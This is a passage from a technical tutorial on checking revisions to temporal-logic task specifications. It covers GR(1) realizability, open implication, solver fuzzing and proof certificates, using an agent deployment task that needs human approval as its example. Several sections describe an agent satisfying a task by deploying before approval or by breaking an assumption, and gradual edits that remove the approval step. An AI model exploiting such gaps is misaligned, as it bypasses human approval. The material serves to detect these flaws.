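The last version permits three traces that the second does not: ∅;{a}, {d};{a} and {d};{a,d}. In two of them the agent deploys before approval, which is unsafe if the first approval creates the backup. Changing the assumption "approval comes eventually" to "approval comes within an hour" is a more plausible edit with the same effect. If an hour passes without approval, the assumption fails and the agent may deploy anyway. A reviewer who reads only the guarantees will miss this, because they haven't changed.

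Weakening an assumption makes the task stricter, which counteracts the effect of weakening a guarantee. If an edit does both, classifying the revision requires comparing the whole formulas, using new ∧ ¬old as before.

Strengthening assumptions can make an impossible task possible. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives an example in which a system must grant requests, but the environment can keep the grant signal off forever by constantly sending "cancel". Assuming that "cancel" never occurs makes the task possible, but the resulting system ignores "cancel".

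### Systems that make an assumption fail

An assumption can also fail because of what the agent does. In an example from *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), a system must grant every request at the next step. The specification assumes that the environment makes infinitely many requests and never repeats one before a grant. A system that grants nothing satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment can only repeat it too early or stop making requests, and either breaks an assumption.

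The same can happen to the deployment task. Suppose the editor adds a second assumption, that no approval comes after a deployment:

G(d → X G ¬a).

The new assumption may well be true, since people have little reason to approve a deployment that has already happened. But an agent that always deploys at the first step now satisfies the task. If approval comes at that step, the deployment is allowed. If it doesn't, the task is satisfied because an assumption is broken, either the new one if approval comes later or the old one if it never comes. Before the edit, this agent failed the task whenever approval came late.

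Maoz and Ringert, in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, call a specification non-well-separated if a system can satisfy it by forcing the environment to violate the assumptions. The problem was common among the 79 specifications they examined. Their tool also finds a minimal set of assumptions that causes it. In the deployment example, that set consists of both assumptions. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), on robot controllers, describes a check that uses only the assumptions to determine whether the system has a strategy that makes one of them fail. A team that edits an assumption should run such a check on both versions.

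Some methods for synthesising a system from its specification avoid the problem. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) rules out strategies that win by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, also build controllers that never block an assumption, and they add quick tests for detecting the problem. Neither method helps with a trained agent, which may discover that deploying at once works. A conformance check would accept that behaviour.

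### Comparing systems instead of traces

With only the assumption F a, the deployment task permits the trace {d} followed by ∅ forever, because approval never comes. No agent that satisfies the task on every input can produce this trace. When the agent deploys, it can't know that approval will never come, and if approval came at the next step, the agent would have failed. A trace comparison would still report the trace as unsafe permitted behaviour, because it treats *a* and *d* alike, although the agent controls only *d*.

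An extreme case is

G(o ↔ X i),

where the system controls *o* and the environment controls *i*. Every infinite sequence of inputs has exactly one matching sequence of outputs, so plenty of traces satisfy the formula. Yet no system can, because it would have to choose *o* before seeing the next *i*, and the environment could then choose the opposite value. If a revision changes the formula to G(o ↔ X ¬i), the two versions have no trace in common and a trace comparison calls them incomparable. For anyone building a system, nothing has changed, since both versions are impossible.

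*Open Implication* (Greimel, Bloem and colleagues, 2008) compares specifications by the systems that satisfy them. A formula φ open-implies ψ if every system that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, and the two are open equivalent if each open-implies the other. A system here must accept every input and choose its outputs without knowing future inputs. Ordinary implication guarantees open implication, but not vice versa.

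The deployment task shows the difference. Compare

F a → ((¬d U a) ∧ F d)

with

(¬d W a) ∧ (F a → F d),

where W is "weak until", which does not require approval ever to come. The first formula permits more traces, namely those with deployments and no approval. But a system that satisfies the first formula can never deploy before approval, so it satisfies the second as well, and the two are open equivalent. The second is also more convenient for a safety check. If the first approval creates the backup, every feasible trace it permits is safe.

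A verification project at the chip maker STMicroelectronics motivated the work of Greimel and colleagues. One requirement was that, from some time on, the numbers of requests and acknowledgments must be equal. Another was that acknowledgments must never outnumber requests. An acknowledgment followed by a request satisfies the first requirement but violates the second. But a system that sends an acknowledgment early can't guarantee that a request will follow, so every system that meets the first requirement also meets the second.

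Greimel and colleagues prove that φ open-implies ψ exactly when every trace in L(φ) \ L(ψ) is clairvoyant. A clairvoyant trace satisfies φ, but at some step its output is one that no strategy could follow up correctly for all future inputs. With the new version as φ and the old one as ψ, the relevant set is thus new minus old without the clairvoyant traces. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Build a deterministic automaton that recognises the systems satisfying φ. It reads each system as a tree that branches on every possible input.
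2. Find the winning states, from which at least one system can still satisfy φ.
3. Turn this into an automaton over traces by keeping an output only if every possible input then leads to a winning state. The result accepts exactly the traces that some correct system can produce.
4. Convert it into a Büchi automaton.
5. Build a Büchi automaton for ¬ψ.
6. Search for a trace that both Büchi automata accept. If one exists, some system satisfies φ and violates ψ. Otherwise, φ open-implies ψ.

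The algorithm takes time doubly exponential in the length of φ, but its memory use grows only polynomially with the length of ψ. No algorithm can do fundamentally better, because the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. A second version of the algorithm checks small systems first, which may find a difference much sooner.

The first four steps don't involve ψ, so a team can do them once for the new task and reuse the result in two tests. Using the old task as ψ tests whether the new task allows any systems that the old one didn't, and using the safety invariant tests whether every system that satisfies the new task is safe. Both tests pass if no system satisfies the new task, so the team should rule that out first.

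Open implication also assumes that the agent satisfies the task for all inputs. An agent trained where nobody ever gives approval may learn to deploy immediately. It has satisfied the deployment task on every run so far, but the open implication test doesn't cover it because it would fail if someone gave a late approval.

### GR(1) and realizability

A specification is realizable if some system satisfies it whatever the environment does. Deciding this for LTL is 2EXPTIME-complete, so many tools use a restricted form called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification divides the facts into inputs and outputs, and states three kinds of condition for both the environment and the system:

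- Initial conditions restrict the first step.
- Safety conditions restrict how one step may follow another.
- Recurring conditions must hold infinitely often.

The environment's conditions are the assumptions and the system's are the guarantees.

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, treat realizability as a game. At each step, the environment chooses inputs and the system responds with outputs. The algorithm starts with all states and repeatedly removes those from which the system can't win, leaving the winning states. The specification is realizable if, for every permitted first input, the system can choose an output that leads to a winning state. With *m* recurring assumptions, *n* recurring guarantees and *N* states, the algorithm takes on the order of *mnN*² operations on sets of states, but *N* doubles with every added fact.

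Most GR(1) tools require strict realizability, meaning that the system must obey its safety conditions for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. Bloem and colleagues illustrate why with an input *x* and an output *y*. The environment must keep *x* true and make *x* and *y* equal infinitely often. The system must keep *y* equal to *x* and make *y* false infinitely often, which is impossible while *x* stays true. Under plain implication, the system can still win by always setting *y* to the opposite of *x*. This breaks its safety condition but also prevents the environment from meeting its recurring assumption. Under strict realizability, the specification is unrealizable, so the engineer learns of the fault.

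Strict realizability would also stop the agent that deploys at the first step without approval, because the environment has not broken any safety condition by then. But it doesn't stop a system from avoiding its recurring guarantees. Suppose an agent must run tests infinitely often, assuming that the job queue becomes empty infinitely often. If the agent can add jobs, it can keep the queue from becoming empty and never run a test.

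Greimel and colleagues adapted open implication to GR(1). Their program computes the winning states for φ, combines the games for the two formulas, and looks for a path through those winning states that satisfies φ and violates ψ. The number of set operations is cubic in the size of φ's game and quadratic in the size of ψ's.

They tested the program on a real revision of a specification for a chip's bus arbiter, which decides which device may use a shared connection. A synthesis tool could build the arbiter for up to seven devices from the old version and up to 15 from the new one, but nobody had proved the versions equivalent. The program showed that the new version open-implies the old one, so every arbiter built from the new version also satisfies the old one. Where the tool could build the arbiter from the old version, doing so took longer than running this test and then building it from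 the new version.

### Reusing a realizability check after an edit

Engineers typically check realizability repeatedly while they write a specification. *Evolution-Aware Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking* (Ma'ayan, Maoz and Ringert, 2025) describes a tool that saves time by storing the old version, its verdict and its winning states. After an edit, the tool first computes a "local difference", which records whether the edit strengthened or weakened the initial, safety and recurring conditions, separately for the assumptions and the guarantees.

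For initial and safety conditions, the tool tests whether one version allows something that the other forbids. A single edit can both strengthen and weaken these conditions. The tool compares recurring conditions one at a time. An edit has weakened them if some old condition does not follow from any single new one, and strengthened them if some new condition does not follow from any single old one.

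This comparison is sound, because the tool never misses a change that would make a reuse rule give a wrong answer. But it is incomplete, because it ignores how conditions work together. Suppose the guarantees already require every deployment to create a log entry and deployments to happen infinitely often. Adding "log entries happen infinitely often" changes nothing, but the tool still reports a strengthening because the new condition doesn't follow from the old recurring condition alone. The only consequence is a missed chance to reuse the old result. An exact comparison would be at least as hard as checking realizability again.

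The tool then looks for a rule that applies. The last column of the table shows how many of 3,100 pairs of consecutive versions each rule covered.

| Rule | Old verdict | Edit | What the tool does | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | either | no difference | keeps the verdict | 444 |
| S2 | unrealizable | only stronger guarantees or weaker assumptions | answers "unrealizable" | 95 |
| S3 | realizable | only weaker guarantees or stronger assumptions | answers "realizable" | 214 |
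| A1 | realizable | no weaker guarantees or stronger assumptions, apart from initial conditions | starts the search from the old winning states | 740 |
| A2 | unrealizable | no stronger guarantees or weaker assumptions, apart from initial conditions | searches for states where the environment wins, starting from the old ones | 560 |
| A3 | realizable | only initial conditions, in the system's disfavour | checks the new initial states against the old winning states | 45 |
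| A4 | unrealizable | only initial conditions, in the system's favour | makes the same check for the environment | 43 |

Rule S3 is correct because the system's old winning strategy still wins. The old assumptions already allowed every environment move that the new ones allow, so the strategy has a response to each. That response obeys the old safety guarantees and therefore the new, weaker ones. The same holds for the initial conditions. If the environment meets all the new recurring assumptions, it also meets the old ones, since each old one follows from a new one. The strategy then meets the old recurring guarantees and therefore the new ones, since each new one follows from an old one.

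The same argument in reverse justifies A1. After such an edit, the system still can't win from any state where it couldn't win before, so the search can exclude those states from the start.

The 3,100 pairs come from 44 projects in which 11 teams of computer science students specified four robot systems. At least one rule applied to 69% of the pairs, not counting pairs of identical files. The average time per check fell from 34.6 to 23.4 seconds, but the median fell only from 4.0 to 3.6. Loading the old version took 2.6 seconds on average, so a typical check can be sped up only a little.

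The rules help most when a check is slow. Where a rule applied to a check that originally took over a minute, the check ran about 8 times faster on average. Rules S1 to S3, A3 and A4 made these checks roughly 26 to 42 times faster, and A2 nearly five times. A1, the rule that applied most often, reduced the time by only 11% on average, which was not statistically significant. A rule applied to 28 of the checks that exceeded the ten-minute limit, and 19 of these finished in time with the rules. Two other checks timed out only when the tool used the rules.

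Ma'ayan and colleagues found that the tool gave the same verdicts as ordinary checks on this collection. But industrial specifications may change differently from those in student projects.

A "realizable" verdict shows only that some system can satisfy the new version, not that the newly allowed behaviour is safe. Rule S3 gives this verdict for exactly the edits that loosen a task. Suppose the deployment task assumes that approval eventually comes, and guarantees both "no deployment before approval" and "eventually a deployment". If an editor deletes the first guarantee, S3 still gives the verdict "realizable", although an agent may now deploy at the first step without a backup.

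### Adapting a specification after an assumption fails

Sometimes a team revises a specification because the real environment has broken an assumption. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, start from a realizable specification and a recorded trace that violates its assumptions. They look for a new realizable version with weaker assumptions that allow the trace, and the same or weaker guarantees. Replacing all the assumptions and guarantees with "true" meets these requirements, but the resulting specification no longer constrains anything.

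They therefore need a way to rank the solutions. "Weaker" means the same for a formula as "loosened" does for a task, but Georgescu and colleagues apply this order to the assumptions and guarantees separately. They prefer one solution to another in three cases:

- It has stronger guarantees and equivalent assumptions.
- It has stronger assumptions and equivalent guarantees.
- It has stronger assumptions and stronger guarantees.

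If two solutions have incomparable guarantees, neither is preferable on logical grounds and a person has to choose.

Preferring stronger assumptions is unusual, because a system that needs only weaker ones works in more environments. Georgescu and colleagues argue that a single trace is little evidence for a large change. If the first repair weakens the assumptions too far in one direction, later unexpected behaviour may force a further weakening that makes the guarantees impossible to meet. In one of their examples, two different weakenings each preserve every guarantee, but the strongest GR(1) assumption they found that covers both makes the specification unrealizable.

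The method weakens conditions in three ways. It can add a requirement to the "if" part, add an alternative to the "then" part, or require something eventually instead of immediately. It works as follows:

1. It weakens the violated assumptions until they allow the recorded trace.
2. If any of the resulting specifications are realizable, it keeps all the guarantees and goes to step 4.
3. Otherwise, it asks a synthesis tool how the environment can defeat the system, weakens the guarantees to allow those plays, and repeats this until it finds realizable versions.
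4. It discards solutions that are worse under the ranking and tries to merge the rest.

One test case is a bus arbiter that must never grant access while the bus is locked. The specification assumes that the bus is never locked, but then someone locks it. An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting access. The result was realizable but allowed the arbiter to grant access while the bus was locked. A better repair assumes only that the bus keeps becoming available, and preserves every guarantee.

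Georgescu and colleagues compared their method with one that only deletes conditions. On all five test cases, their method gave a preferable result and kept guarantees equivalent to the original ones, while deletion weakened the guarantees in three. However, the search requires a lot of computation. Even for a three-fact version of the mine pump in Carvalho's example, it went through 4,571 candidate specifications before selecting one, so the method suits advance planning better than repairs during a run.

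The mine pump also shows that preserving every guarantee can be of limited use. The recorded trace has methane and high water at once, so the two rules for the pump conflict. The adapted specification can therefore be realizable only if its assumptions let the controller avoid this situation. If the situation occurs anyway, the controller has no usable instruction. A person may therefore prefer to weaken one of the rules, as in the repairs that Carvalho compared.

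Weakening only the assumptions tightens the task, so by the carry-over rules an old "safe" verdict should still hold if the environment model it relied on is still correct. The trace that broke the assumption may also contradict that model. If it does, the team has to correct the model and repeat the safety check, even though the agent's guarantees haven't changed.

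## Checking that a reported result can be relied on

When a tool reports a difference, its evidence is easy to check. If it returns {d};{a}, a reviewer only has to confirm that the new task permits this trace and the old task forbids it. "No new behaviour" and "still safe" are claims about every trace, so no single example can confirm them. Such a claim can be wrong because the tool has a bug, and even a true claim can mislead.

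### When the new task permits nothing

Suppose an editor swaps the two facts in the until clause by mistake and also forbids approving and deploying in the same step:

(¬a U d) ∧ F a ∧ G ¬(a ∧ d).

The trace {d};{a} satisfies this formula, but no feasible trace does on the platform that locks the deploy command until a human approves. The set of feasible satisfying traces is therefore empty, and the permission check passes because an empty set is a subset of every set. The comparison finds no feasible new behaviour and classifies the revision as a tightening, which lets the team keep its old "safe" verdict. These results are all correct, but no agent can complete the task, and the results don't predict what an agent will do when it tries.

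A checker can return "safe" simply because the task permits no feasible trace. Replacing the safety invariant with "false", which no trace satisfies, tests for this. If the checker still returns "safe", no feasible trace is permitted. Requesting a feasible permitted trace from the tool gives the same information, and any trace it finds is an example that a person can read.

One trace may not be enough. If none of the remaining traces contains a deployment, G(d → b) holds only because d is never true. The reviewer should therefore ask for a trace with an ordinary approved deployment and one example of each other behaviour the task is meant to allow.

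### When the old verdict is out of date

Checking only the new behaviours relies on the old proof, and so on the environment model and invariant used in that proof. The result may be unreliable if the model has changed since the old verdict, or if the report doesn't identify the model.

To test whether the earlier safety result still holds, the team rechecks the stored proof against the current model and invariant, using the three solver calls described earlier, before looking at the revision. If the proof fails or nobody stored one, the old task may still be safe, but the team needs to run a full check of the new one. Each verdict should therefore include the exact versions of the formula, the proposition list, the environment model, the invariant and the tool. A conformance verdict also needs the version of the agent, because retraining can change its behaviour.

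### When the search stopped too soon

Some tools search only for traces up to a fixed length. A phrase such as "no counterexample up to depth 20" indicates this kind of search. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes reliance on deep but incomplete searches as common in industry.

Suppose a revision adds a waiver to the original deployment task that lets the agent deploy without approval after 20 steps with neither an approval nor a deployment. The shortest difference trace has 20 empty steps followed by {d}, so a search up to length 20 finds no difference. The product of the two automata has 25 reachable states, so a search up to length 24 would have been complete. A reviewer should ask for this bound and treat a shorter search, a timeout or a random sample as inconclusive if it finds no difference.

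### When the solver is wrong

If an LTL solver wrongly answers that new ∧ ¬old is unsatisfiable, the team receives a report of no new behaviour.

In *SpecBCFuzz*, Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs. They tested 21 configurations of four LTL solvers (NuSMV, Black, Aalta and PLTL) and found bugs in 18 of them.

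Their method generates formulas that are hard to judge without considering every part. It relies on boundary conditions, which contradict a set of goals taken together but become consistent with them if any one goal is removed. For the mine pump, "high water and methane eventually occur together" is a boundary condition, and a solver needs both of the pump's goals to find the contradiction. Comparing two nearly equivalent tasks may be difficult for similar reasons. The method works as follows:

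1. It computes boundary conditions for published specifications. The experiment used 25 specifications with 346 conditions.
2. It mutates each specification, favouring versions that stay close to the original in wording and meaning.
3. It joins each mutant to each boundary condition and runs all the solvers on the result.
4. It takes the majority answer as correct and reruns any solver that disagrees 100 times. A solver that repeats the same wrong answer has a soundness bug, and one whose answers vary is "flaky".

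This produced 368,716 formulas that triggered a bug. Most only crashed a solver, and one old version of Black accounted for over 300,000 of the crashes. Wrong answers are more serious because they can mislead users, and both versions of Aalta gave some. PLTL's newest algorithm gave wrong answers to formulas of the form G ¬(…), which is the form of the rule against approving and deploying in the same step. NuSMV's algorithm based on binary decision diagrams (BDDs) showed no bugs, and neither did Spin, a model checker that the team tested separately.

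A standard benchmark of 3,723 formulas exposed none of these faults, so a clean benchmark record is weak evidence that a solver is correct.

Carvalho and colleagues grouped the failures into 16 bugs. When they published, the position was as follows:

| Solver | Fixed in a later version | Confirmed, not yet fixed | Under investigation | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuSMV | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
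| Aalta | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| PLTL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

NuSMV has had two releases since the versions in the study. The announcement of *Version 2.7.0* (2024) mentions many bug fixes but doesn't identify them, and *Version 2.7.1* (2025) only fixes compilation on macOS. It is therefore unclear whether the two open NuSMV bugs remain, and there appears to be no public record of fixes for the nine in the other solvers. Carvalho and colleagues published the formulas that trigger the bugs, so a team can run them on its own installation.

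Commercial tools have similar faults. *Equifuzz*, a fuzzer described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), generates complicated hardware designs that are equivalent to trivial ones by construction. It found soundness bugs in major equivalence checkers, which engineers rely on when they approve a chip design. The vendors have since fixed the bugs.

Before accepting "no new behaviour", a team can run the same procedure on an edit with a known answer. For example, the edit from (¬d U a) ∧ F d to F a ∧ F d must produce a difference trace. This test also catches a script that passes the two versions to the solver in the wrong order, because old minus new is empty for this edit.

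### A second tool and a simple evaluator

Carvalho's thesis tests a "reliable portfolio", which runs several LTL solvers and answers only when two agree. Fuzzing found bugs in an ordinary portfolio, which returns the first answer it gets, but none in the reliable one. The reliable portfolio was also faster than NuSMV alone.

The second tool should use a different algorithm and come from different developers. Two versions of one tool can share a fault, as Aalta's did. Even independent tools will return the same wrong result if the same script gives both the wrong formula, so someone should also write the second tool's input separately.

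If either tool reports a difference, the team should replay the trace on both formulas. *Once4All* (2025), a study of fuzzing for another kind of logic solver, describes "invalid model" bugs, where the solver correctly returns "satisfiable" but gives an example that doesn't satisfy the formula. A comparison tool with this fault would correctly report a difference but show the reviewer a behaviour that isn't an example of it.

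An evaluator for finite traces can be very short. It starts at the last step and works backwards, using the until rule from formula progression. For {d};{a}, it computes:

| Formula | At step 2, {a} | At step 1, {d} |
|---|---|---|
| ¬d U a | true | false |
| F d | false | true |
| F a | true | true |

The column for step 1 gives the verdicts for the whole trace. The old task requires the first two formulas, so it forbids the trace, while the new task requires only the last two, so the trace is permitted. For a lasso, the evaluator goes backwards through the loop twice so that values at the start of the loop can affect those at its end. The replay should also confirm that the environment model can produce the trace, and test the trace against the safety invariant.

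The same evaluator can check the translation from formulas to automata, for example by comparing each formula with its DFA on every trace of up to five steps. This catches many translation errors but doesn't prove that there are none.

### Certificates for "safe" and "no difference"

A certificate can confirm that no difference exists, which replaying traces can't do. The certificate contains a proof that a small, separate program can check, so the reader doesn't have to trust the model checker. The stored inductive invariant from the deployment example is such a certificate.

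Since 2024, the Hardware Model Checking Competition has required certificates in the track where tools prove safety properties of circuits. In 2025, an answer there counted only if a separate program had validated it (HWMCC (2025)). For an unsafe circuit, the certificate is a trace. For a safe one, it is a second circuit, called a witness circuit. Froleyks and colleagues define five conditions for it, which a SAT solver checks:

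- Three conditions show that the witness circuit can imitate every run of the original, and that if its own property holds, so does the original's. They cover the initial states, the transitions and the property.
- Two conditions show that the witness circuit's property is an inductive invariant.

Another quick check rules out circular definitions of the initial values. A model checker can simplify or extend a circuit before proving it safe, and the first three conditions connect that proof to the original circuit. The checker still relies on a SAT solver, but SAT solvers can also produce checkable proofs.

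In the 2024 competition, the winning tool, rIC3, solved 248 of 319 problems, and checking its certificates added 34% to the total time. Unsafe circuits made up about 30% of the problems that tools solved, yet replaying their traces took only 2% of rIC3's checking time. Checking proofs of safety took nearly all the rest. Even with checking time included, rIC3 outperformed ABC, a leading model checker that produces no certificates.

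Certification is less established for liveness properties than for safety properties. Biere, Froleyks and Preiner (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*, report that tools had to supply counterexamples to liveness properties, but that proofs were still optional. A team comparing tasks such as G F p and F G p may therefore find fewer tools that can certify "no difference". The deployment tasks don't have this problem because comparing them reduces to a safety question.

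Certificates can also become extremely long. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) avoids this with a model checker that answers queries about its own calculation. The checker handles computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures, and can require some conditions to hold infinitely often, which is enough to express whether a Büchi automaton for new ∧ ¬old accepts any trace.

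iSMC records every operation it performs on Boolean functions. A separate verifier treats these functions as polynomials, with "x and y" as xy, "not x" as 1 − x, and "x or y" as x + y − xy. It then asks for their values at random points, using arithmetic modulo a large prime. Each answer about the result of an operation leads to questions about its inputs, until only single variables and constants remain, which the verifier can evaluate itself.

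Testing with random numbers catches errors that random true-or-false values would often miss. Suppose a faulty tool treats "x or y" as "exactly one of x and y". The two differ only when both x and y are true, so a random true-or-false test catches the error one time in four. As polynomials, they are x + y − xy and x + y − 2xy, which are equal only if x or y is zero. The prime in the experiments is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, so a test with random numbers almost always catches the error.

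On 53 problems that iSMC could solve within 15 minutes, the verifier took at most 3.6 seconds, and the chance of accepting a wrong result was at most about one in four million. However, iSMC took 5.84 times as long as NuSMV on average, and producing the answers for the verifier roughly doubled iSMC's solving time. Czerner and colleagues also describe a variant that saves memory by assuming that the model checker keeps no record of earlier questions. This variant protects against bugs but not against a server designed to deceive.

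For environments with random outcomes, *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates for claims about probabilities, such as the claim that every request is served with a probability above 0.9.

All these certificates apply only to the model the checker received. If someone translated the task wrongly or left a transition out of the environment, the certificate will be valid for the wrong task or environment.

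### Many small revisions

Suppose backups now always exist, so the safety invariant holds whatever the agent does. The team has accepted the waiver that lets the agent deploy after 20 steps without approval. The team then shortens the wait one step at a time, until the agent may deploy immediately and the task no longer requires approval.

Together, the revisions add about a third of all long traces, and the final version permits every trace that begins with an unapproved deployment. But each revision looks minor compared with the version before it. For example, when the wait drops from 12 steps to 11, the reviewer sees a deployment after 11 empty steps, and the previous version already allowed one after 12. The first 16 reductions each add less than 0.1% of all long traces.

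If every revision passes a complete safety check with the same environment model and invariant, the revisions can't together produce an unsafe task, because each version's proof extends the previous one. The danger is in what the invariant doesn't cover, which here is human approval.

The team should therefore also compare each revision with a fixed baseline, the last version that someone reviewed as a whole. When the revision is compared with the original task, the same deployment after 11 empty steps appears beside a trace with an approval, so the reviewer can see that the approval is missing. The baseline should change only after another full review. This adds one comparison per revision, but the team can reuse the baseline's automaton.

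### Acceptance checklist

Before accepting "no new behaviour" or "still safe":

1. Confirm that every proposition has the same meaning in both versions.
2. Ask for a feasible trace of each behaviour that the new task should still permit.
3. Recheck the stored proof against the current environment model and invariant.
4. If the search had a length limit, ask for the bound that makes it complete.
5. Run the procedure on an edit with a known difference.
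6. Repeat the comparison with an independent tool, and replay every difference trace on both formulas.
7. Obtain a certificate for the final verdict and check it with a separate program.
8. Compare the new version with the fixed baseline as well as with the last version.
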